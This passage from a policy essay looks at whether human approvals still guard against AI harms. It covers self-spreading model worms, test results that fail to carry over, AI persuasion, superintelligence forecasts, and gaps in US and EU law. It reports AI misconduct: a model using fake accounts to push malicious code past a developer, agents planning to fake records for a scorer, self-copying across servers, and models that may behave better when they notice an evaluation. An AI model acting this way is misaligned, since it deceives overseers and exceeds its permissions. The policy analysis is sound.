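With these numbers, the spread keeps growing when *q* exceeds about 3%. A small change in *q* near that point affects the spread much more than the same change elsewhere. In Palisade's chain of servers, each step took about 54 minutes, so ten generations at that speed would take about nine hours. A real worm would be slower, because it would also have to search for targets.

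R is an average, so whether a worm spreads also depends on chance. When R is 1.65 and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a worm that starts from one copy has about a one in three chance of dying out, usually because the first few copies fail to spread. If the worm survives, its growth eventually slows as it runs out of suitable machines.

The value of *s* is also uncertain. It could be far below 0.33 against real servers with monitoring. If it were 0.1, R would be only 0.5 even when 5% of machines were suitable. But better models raise *s*. With Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, R would exceed 1 once *q* passed about 1.2%.

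A low *q* is less reassuring if each copy can try many more machines. Computers can search the internet quickly, and a copy that tried 1,000 machines instead of 100 would have an R of 3.3 even if only 1% of them were suitable. The number of machines a copy tries depends partly on how long it survives, so defenders can lower *n* by finding copies quickly.

The formula also works for instructions, if *n* is the number of other agents an infected agent meets. With AgentWorm's success rate of 63% and no sandboxes, an agent that met two others would infect 1.26 on average, and the worm would spread. If half the agents had sandboxes, the average would fall to 0.63 and the worm would die out. The number of meetings is hypothetical, and this simple version assumes that the instructions aren't corrupted as they pass between agents.

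### Spread depends on earlier choices

None of these kinds of spread requires a new decision to use AI, but each depends on decisions people have already made. How far a worm can go depends on the share of suitable machines, *q*, which results from what people bought, connected to the internet, updated and left on default settings.

For now, even copied weights depend largely on people who have adopted AI, because a company that owns a server capable of running a 119-gigabyte model probably bought it for AI work. Models small enough to run on household devices would depend less on adoption. Someone who bought a TV box to watch films could end up hosting an AI model without having chosen to use one.

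The spread of instructions and behaviour depends much more on people adopting AI. A person who has no agent has nothing for AgentWorm to infect, and cheating can't spread through a company that has no agents. Not using AI protects people and companies from infection, but not from what infected agents might do to them. For example, an attacker who controlled thousands of OpenClaw agents could use them against a hospital that had never installed one.

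Deciding not to install more agents doesn't make the existing ones safer. Someone has to disconnect them, fix their flaws or change their settings. Installing more agents can also make the problem worse, even if each agent stays the same. If the number of agents in shared conversations doubles, each infected agent may exchange messages with twice as many others.

Partial action can do more against a worm than against an attack that needs only one attacker. When half of the 300 potential attackers in the earlier example gave up AI, the chance of an attack fell only from 95% to 78%. But if owners fixed half of the suitable machines in the table's 5% case, R would fall from 1.65 to 0.83 and the worm would die out, even if the owners didn't know which machines it would try next.

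Default settings are important for the same reason. Persuading 20,000 OpenClaw users to turn on the sandbox one at a time would be slow, and each would mostly be protecting other people. OpenClaw's developers could turn it on by default for new installations with one decision. Users who needed more access could still turn it off, but they would have to choose the riskier setting deliberately.

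## Do human approvals still protect against very capable AI?

A person's approval protects others only if that person knows enough to recognise a bad proposal and is free to reject it. Suppose an AI agent looks after a hospital's computers and asks a technician to approve each change. A technician who has tested the change on a spare machine can make an informed decision. But if the technician gets 200 requests a day, sees only the agent's own summaries, and has a manager who complains about delays, the technician will approve most of the agent's mistakes.

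Competition can take away the freedom to refuse AI, as it did for the two insurers. More capable AI could leave the people who decide worse informed, by behaving well in tests and badly afterwards, or by persuading them to approve it. Some researchers also worry that *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might not need anyone's approval.

### Does good behaviour in tests carry over?

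In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to make an AI system prove itself in low-stakes work before trusting it with high-stakes work. They use this to answer the fear that a powerful system would follow an instruction too literally, with disastrous results. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or robbed the shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important.

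A clean record is useful evidence. If a system completes *n* tasks without failing, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n, which is one in 1,000 after 3,000 tasks. But this assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, so the record is much less informative about a system that acts differently when it has more power or recognises a test.

Anthropic has to judge this when it decides whether to use a new model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in its current models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. It also listed ways this could be wrong, for example that a model's abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, or that models might notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company rated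 the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

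If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, its good behaviour is weak evidence about a more capable successor. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), one Anthropic researcher drew a similar distinction between current models, most of which they considered pretty well aligned, and future ones, which they remained very worried about.

A company can also miss a warning sign that it has promised to act on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its automated filters for eleven months, and it revised its assessment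 of chemical and biological risks. People who had relied on the earlier assessment were free to object, but they had the wrong information.

Training can reduce the problems that companies know how to measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It found fixes for all ten without reducing the models' capabilities. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether such training makes a model safer or teaches it to game the benchmark. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence, because companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

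Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, partly because the models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

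Even an improvement in test results can be hard to interpret. In the AISI tests of July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Someone deciding whether to give a newer model more access would need to know which explanation is right.

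Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works well for obvious failures like the robot's, which people would notice in low-stakes work. It works much less well for behaviour that appears only in particular situations, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that such behaviour is common enough to matter.

### Can AI persuade the people who decide?

In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack that needed a person's approval. The model tried to get that approval by deception, using fake accounts to pressure an open-source developer into accepting its malicious code, as XenoSpectrum describes.

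Researchers have mostly studied AI persuasion in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, using 19 models and 707 political issues. When they combined the methods that made AI most persuasive, a conversation moved opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed.

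Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to each person made much less difference. The most persuasive models presented a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People asked to approve a proposal could therefore see a long list of apparent facts whether the proposal is well supported or misleading.

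The effect was smaller when people already had firm views. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

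AI may not need to argue, because professionals sometimes follow its advice when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Scans classified correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans classified correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
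| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong. Teaching people about AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who saw only correct advice from a chatbot scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning. Those who saw advice with errors in half of the cases scored 73%, although they were free to ignore it.

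Some professionals trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 180 radiologists with an AI system that was more accurate than almost two thirds of them. Its advice didn't improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave it too little weight. So people don't always defer to AI, and they often can't tell when they should.

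None of these researchers tested whether AI could get an institution to approve something dangerous. The people in the political experiments had little to lose by changing their minds, and the doctors worked alone on test cases. A hospital or ministry can ask several people to check a proposal, assign someone to argue against it, and take weeks to decide.

Requiring several people to approve an AI system gives less protection if they all ask the same AI for advice. Suppose a committee approves a system only if all three members agree, and each member has an independent 20% chance of approving a dangerous one. The chance that all three approve it is 0.8%. Now suppose they consult an AI adviser that wrongly calls a dangerous system safe 10% of the time. When it does, each member independently has an 80% chance of believing it and approving the system. When it warns them, they all reject the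 system. Each member's chance of approving a dangerous system falls to 8%, but the chance that all three approve it rises to 5.1%, about six times what it was, because the adviser's errors mislead them all at once.

Officials and companies already use AI for advice. The AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Anthropic's August report included Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can find mistakes that people miss, but it shouldn't count as an independent check of Claude's safety.

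### Would superintelligence need anyone's consent?

The AI Futures Project thinks arguments based on what today's AI can do will soon be irrelevant. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicted that AI would begin to improve itself within two to ten years. AI companies could use each new model immediately to develop the next. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Officials might still have to give their approval, but the AI would have helped to shape their reasons for giving it.

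The group also doubts that AI has to learn slowly from the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group concludes that current AI needs too much data and that future AI could need much less. It also rejects the objection that intelligence is too vague to compare. Mozart was clearly smarter than a tree shrew, even if we can't say whether he was smarter than Einstein, and superintelligence might exceed us by a similarly obvious margin.

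Narayanan and Kapoor reply that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence alone doesn't provide it. In their November 2026 position statement, Kapoor and colleagues say, for example, that AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want to make trials faster and more efficient, but they don't expect superintelligence to make the problem disappear. Their doubts about AI doing open-ended research rest partly on a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents.

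Clinical trials are delayed both by the wait for a regulator's permission and by the time patients' bodies take to respond to treatment. Permission is a human decision, so a very persuasive superintelligence might obtain it sooner. Persuasion can't make patients' bodies respond faster, although better simulations might replace some trials. Neither kind of delay would hold back a cyberattack.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to sceptics of superintelligence but finds none of their arguments decisive. He thinks they show, at most, that AI will improve itself more slowly, its abilities will be more uneven, and society will change more gradually. Whether human approvals keep working may depend on how fast these changes happen. An institution could learn to check an AI system's advice if it had ten years to adapt,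 but in ten months it might not finish hiring the people to do it.

### What the two camps agree on

Despite these disagreements, the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before *strong AGI*, which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Such systems would learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans.

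Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, things would not be normal at all and their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think developers could build such a system only through long experience in the real world, not in a laboratory. The *AI 2027* team added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before it reached strong AGI.

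Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record in low-stakes work is enough by itself. The joint statement advised people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

The two groups also agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. *AI 2027* is open to handing over some important decisions later, if developers can rigorously show that the AI is safe. But it expects controls that don't depend on alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in them.

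Some of their shared predictions already look too cautious. They expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work independently for long periods, until strong AGI arrived. They also thought it would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But OpenAI's agents organised an attack over several days in July 2026, and in September AI solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof. A mathematical proof is different from an experimental discovery, and neither event means that strong AGI has arrived. However, a hospital technician could become unable to judge AI's proposals before AI matches the best humans at everything.

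### Forecasts in November 2026

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. When the scenario was published in April 2025, the three writers who later signed the joint statement had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033.

A year later, they expected advanced AI much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, every author thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028,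 according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

The AI Futures Project's main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, which doesn't show how far the speedup will go. Forecasts have also moved by several years in both directions since April 2025, so they are a poor basis for planning around a particular year.

Kapoor and colleagues published their position statement on the same day as the update. They too expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. So in November 2026, the two camps disagreed about how much people and institutions would continue to control AI's effects.

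### Which harms would lose their gates?

Each of these failures would affect different threat models.

| If this proved true | Approvals that could stop protecting people | What could still protect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI behaves well in tests but not with more power | A developer's decision to use a model internally, or a utility's decision to let an agent run a power grid | Strict limits on what the system can reach, and a way to switch it off |
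| AI can reliably sway the people who approve its work | A president's decision to launch nuclear weapons on AI advice, or managers' decisions to hand over more control | Evidence from sources the AI can't influence |
| Superintelligence can persuade or bypass almost anyone | Nearly every approval after the system is running | The decision whether to build it |

If a model's good behaviour in tests didn't carry over to real use, human approvals would weaken most as a protection against developer-only harms. People at the company would still approve each model, but they wouldn't know how it would behave outside tests. Accidents such as the power-grid blackout would also become harder to prevent. Protection against job losses would change much less, because a manager who dismisses clerks knows what will happen to them whether or not the AI is aligned.

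If AI could reliably sway decision-makers, the agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could offer little protection. Gradual disempowerment would also be harder to stop, since voters and managers might approve every step. DNA suppliers' approval would still be an obstacle to biological attacks if they checked customers' identities in person, but might not be if they relied on documents that AI could forge.

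A superintelligence that could get around people would remove the protection of human approvals, even for risks that depend on broad adoption of AI, which otherwise require the most approvals. Employers might all refuse to hand over their businesses to AI and still lose control of them. The risk from programs that spread by themselves would change least, because these programs already need no one's approval once they are running.

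The test for gates assumes that a capability already exists. If superintelligence would make later approvals meaningless, the test starts too late, and the decisions that matter are whether to train such a system and how quickly. Only a few companies and governments make those decisions, and they would have to make them before anyone could test the system.

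## Which decisions do current rules guard?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get permission before it trains a more capable AI model. Most of the rules in place in late 2026 instead cover the release or use of a model, and several are voluntary or don't apply yet.

### Training and internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the most direct law on what developers do with models before release. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. About every three months, they must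 also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after they discover it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack fell far below both thresholds. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. It is debatable whether agents that planned to fake records for an automated scorer meet that condition. Even if the attack did qualify, the deadline would have started late because OpenAI was slow to notice the problem.

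SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but it doesn't let the state halt a training run. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification.

The EU's AI Act has larger fines but covers less of what happens before release. If a model passes 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside the Act's main duties.

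The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess four risks throughout a model's development: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined and has to show compliance another way. But even for signatories, these commitments concern models they intend to offer in the EU.

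In September 2026, the White House and six companies agreed on voluntary commitments aimed at developer-only harms. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff in charge enough authority to prevent hacking. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

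According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

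A court ruling could bind OpenAI more tightly than the White House agreement does, but only after harm has happened. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. A private lawsuit described by Duball alleges that the attack broke a California computer-crime law, and cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own.

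Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks companies' voluntary reports are not enough. Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into internal deployment. SB 53 already requires some incident reports and provides some visibility into internal deployment. The power to investigate would have been useful after the July attack, when METR could study only the subjects that it and OpenAI had agreed on.

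### Why companies stopped treating self-copying as a trigger

Company frameworks set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally had one for models that could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, published in 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, and that version 3.0, published in 2026, removed autonomous replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI also moved autonomous replication from the risks it tracks to those it only researches, so this ability alone no longer delays a release.

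Anthropic said in 2024 that it would do more testing once a model reached the checkpoint, and that it hoped to have better threat models for autonomous AI by then. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It listed self-copying as an ability that might cause severe harm but didn't yet meet all these criteria.

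These reasons were more convincing before May 2026, when Palisade showed an open-weight model copying itself through a chain of servers. Researchers can now measure the ability from start to finish, and nobody could easily remedy a spread across thousands of machines. The downgrade matters less if other thresholds cover the same models. A model must be good at hacking to spread through other people's servers, and OpenAI still tracks cyber abilities. But a model could also copy itself by renting servers, which requires little hacking.

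The AI Act's introductory text mentions models "making copies of themselves" as a possible systemic risk, but that text guides how officials read the law and doesn't create a duty. SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, though it lets each developer choose its own thresholds. An American company's framework also has no effect on Alibaba, which released the models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment.

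### Release

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models. The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence to develop or release a model.

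Officials settled the framework's details in August but didn't publish them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which models it covered. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, and appears to leave out open-weight models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework could therefore delay an attacker who needs an American company's newest model, but not one who downloads a Chinese model.

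The framework also reportedly limits employees' access to a model while the government reviews it. This would be an unusual restriction on internal deployment, but it comes late because companies were told to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, which their staff may already have used for months.

The government has also compelled a company to restrict access to its models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners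 at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Two weeks later, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide after the department relaxed its controls at the end of June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, initially released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default.

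The title of the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives one reading of these events. A company that has just seen the government shut off a rival's best model has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" review. But the government may not be able to rely on this power. Mayer Brown calls the controls unprecedented, because the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Since 2009, the department had also maintained that using software over the internet is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order. The process was also quick and informal. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the controls, and that the official in charge said no such review was needed.

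The EU's release rules are better established. Companies that offer general-purpose models there must document them, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that this year's amendments didn't postpone them. The AI Office, which supervises these companies, gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, the amendments didn't change that date either. The Office can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

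Unlike the American framework, these duties cover powerful open-weight models. They also apply wherever the developer is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But a fine would be harder to collect from a developer with no business in Europe, and it wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

Most rules on AI cover only the release of a system or only its use, but a new EU ban covers both. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the ban to systems that could foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. It also forbids people to use any AI system for this purpose. If a company releases an unsafe image generator, a person who misuses it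 in this way is still breaking the law.

### Purchase and use

The main EU rules for broad-adoption harms are the AI Act's duties on *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system. These duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The technician who approves 200 requests a day under pressure from a manager arguably lacks most of these. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance, to assess the effects on people's rights before they start using the system.

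None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them.

| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

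The EU says it delayed the duties because technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were late. The delay may have effects beyond 2027, because the duties won't cover systems already on the market by the deadline unless their design changes significantly. An employer that buys hiring software before then could keep using it without ever having to meet the duties. AI products change often, so many will probably lose this exemption, but officials will have to decide which updates are significant. The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

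Even the full rules would do little for the insurance clerks. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. That would cover software that chooses which clerks to dismiss, but not software that processes claims so that the company needs fewer clerks. Older EU law makes employers consult workers before mass redundancies, whatever the cause, but it doesn't help people who never get a job because of a hiring freeze.

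Regulators of particular industries can guard adoption more firmly because they approve a product before anyone may use it. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe diagnostic device off the market. But its authority depends on the manufacturer's intended use for the product, so it doesn't cover a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a second opinion. EU authorities approve each type of car before sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles under federal rules, and states such as California decide whether driverless ones may use their roads.

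The EU is moving some AI from its general rules to industry-specific ones. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, AI in machinery will come under the machinery regulation, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements, so manufacturers won't have to comply twice. Neither the general nor the industry regulators cover armies, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

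A single attacker will not complete an impact assessment. Criminal law applies to them instead, and the June executive order tells federal prosecutors to prioritize cases of people using AI to break into computers. The threat of prosecution might deter the two undergraduates in the Changsha group if they ever planned to visit the United States, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

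### Shared infrastructure

Some decisions that could prevent harm belong to companies that neither build AI nor use it to cause harm, such as those that rent out computers. An attacker, or a model trying to copy itself, may need to rent computers, and identity checks could stop both. Models failed one such check in AISI's RepliBench tests.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained powerful models. The department had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. Export controls don't clearly cover foreign customers' use of American clouds. Mayer Brown points to a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. The department probably lacks that power now, since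 Congress is considering a bill to grant it. An identity rule also wouldn't stop a worm that breaks into computers instead of renting them.

Rules on synthetic DNA are similarly incomplete. Many suppliers voluntarily check their customers and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that did these checks, but didn't bind suppliers or privately funded customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed making such checks compulsory in December 2025. As long as some suppliers don't do these checks, an attacker refused by one supplier can try another, as the virologists' platform did with AI companies.

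Secure default settings could help contain worms such as AgentWorm. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies to sell software and connected devices with secure default settings. It largely exempts open-source programs that nobody supplies commercially, which may include agents like OpenClaw. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on household devices since 2024. The ban could protect some of the TV boxes in Anthropic's tests, although a capable model might find other ways in.

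The executive order also directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs before attackers find the flaws. Federal agencies must follow the resulting security directives, while rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities can choose whether to accept help with security tools.

### Where the rules leave gaps

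| Rule or policy | Broad-adoption | Single-actor | Developer-only | Self-spreading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Gap | Large developers must plan for misuse | Requires plans and reports, but can't stop a model | Covers loss of control, with thresholds set by developers |
| White House agreement | Gap | Little effect | Voluntary | Voluntary monitoring |
| Company frameworks | Gap | Cover weapons and cyberattacks | Cover some internal use | Self-copying alone is not a trigger |
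| US early-access framework | Gap | Closed models only | Reported limits just before release | Gap |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Little effect | Cover release, including open weights | Weak for models kept in-house | Cover loss of control before release |
| EU high-risk duties | Listed uses only, from December 2027 | Some accidents, but not attackers | Gap | Gap |
| Medical and vehicle approval | Covers approved products | Some accidents, but not attackers | Gap | Gap |
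| Cloud identity checks | Gap | No general US duty in the 2024 proposal's place | Gap | Would affect rented computers only |
| DNA screening | Gap | Incomplete, and biological weapons only | Gap | Gap |
| Secure default settings | Gap | Make some break-ins harder | Little effect | Mostly from December 2027, with open-source exemptions |

Several of these gaps are in the law itself. Even a regulator that enforced every existing rule perfectly couldn't stop an insurer from replacing its clerks, require an American developer to get approval for a training run, or make a volunteer programmer release an agent with its sandbox turned on. Lawmakers may want to leave some of these decisions unregulated. Few governments would want to license every purchase of office software, and harms from broad adoption usually leave more time to write a rule later. The gap for self-spreading systems is harder to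 justify on those grounds, because a worm could spread before a legislature could meet.

Postponed and voluntary rules are also legal gaps, although they can look like enforcement problems. Nobody can fine an employer in 2026 for breaking a duty that starts in 2027, or a developer for missing a date in the White House agreement. The postponed duties will become enforceable without another vote, but the voluntary ones would need one. Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation and that President Trump opposes it.

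In other cases, the law exists but is hard to enforce. California can punish a developer for failing to report an incident, though it largely depends on the developer to discover the incident and describe it honestly. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state another source of information. The EU's amendments go further for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, allowing the office to inspect premises, demand access to a system and appoint outside auditors. For each day a company refuses an inspection, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $2.7 million for the company with revenue of $20 billion.

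## Should safeguards restrict models or strengthen their possible targets?

When a harm can happen even if most people refuse to adopt AI, governments can limit access to the most capable models (nonproliferation) or help hospitals, water companies and other possible targets withstand attacks and recover from them (resilience). Governments can do both, but they have limited money and attention, and AI policy writers disagree about which should come first.

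### The case against relying on restriction

In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Once one capable model gets past the controls, the controls no longer protect anyone. Resilience spreads defences across many places, so a single failure does less damage.

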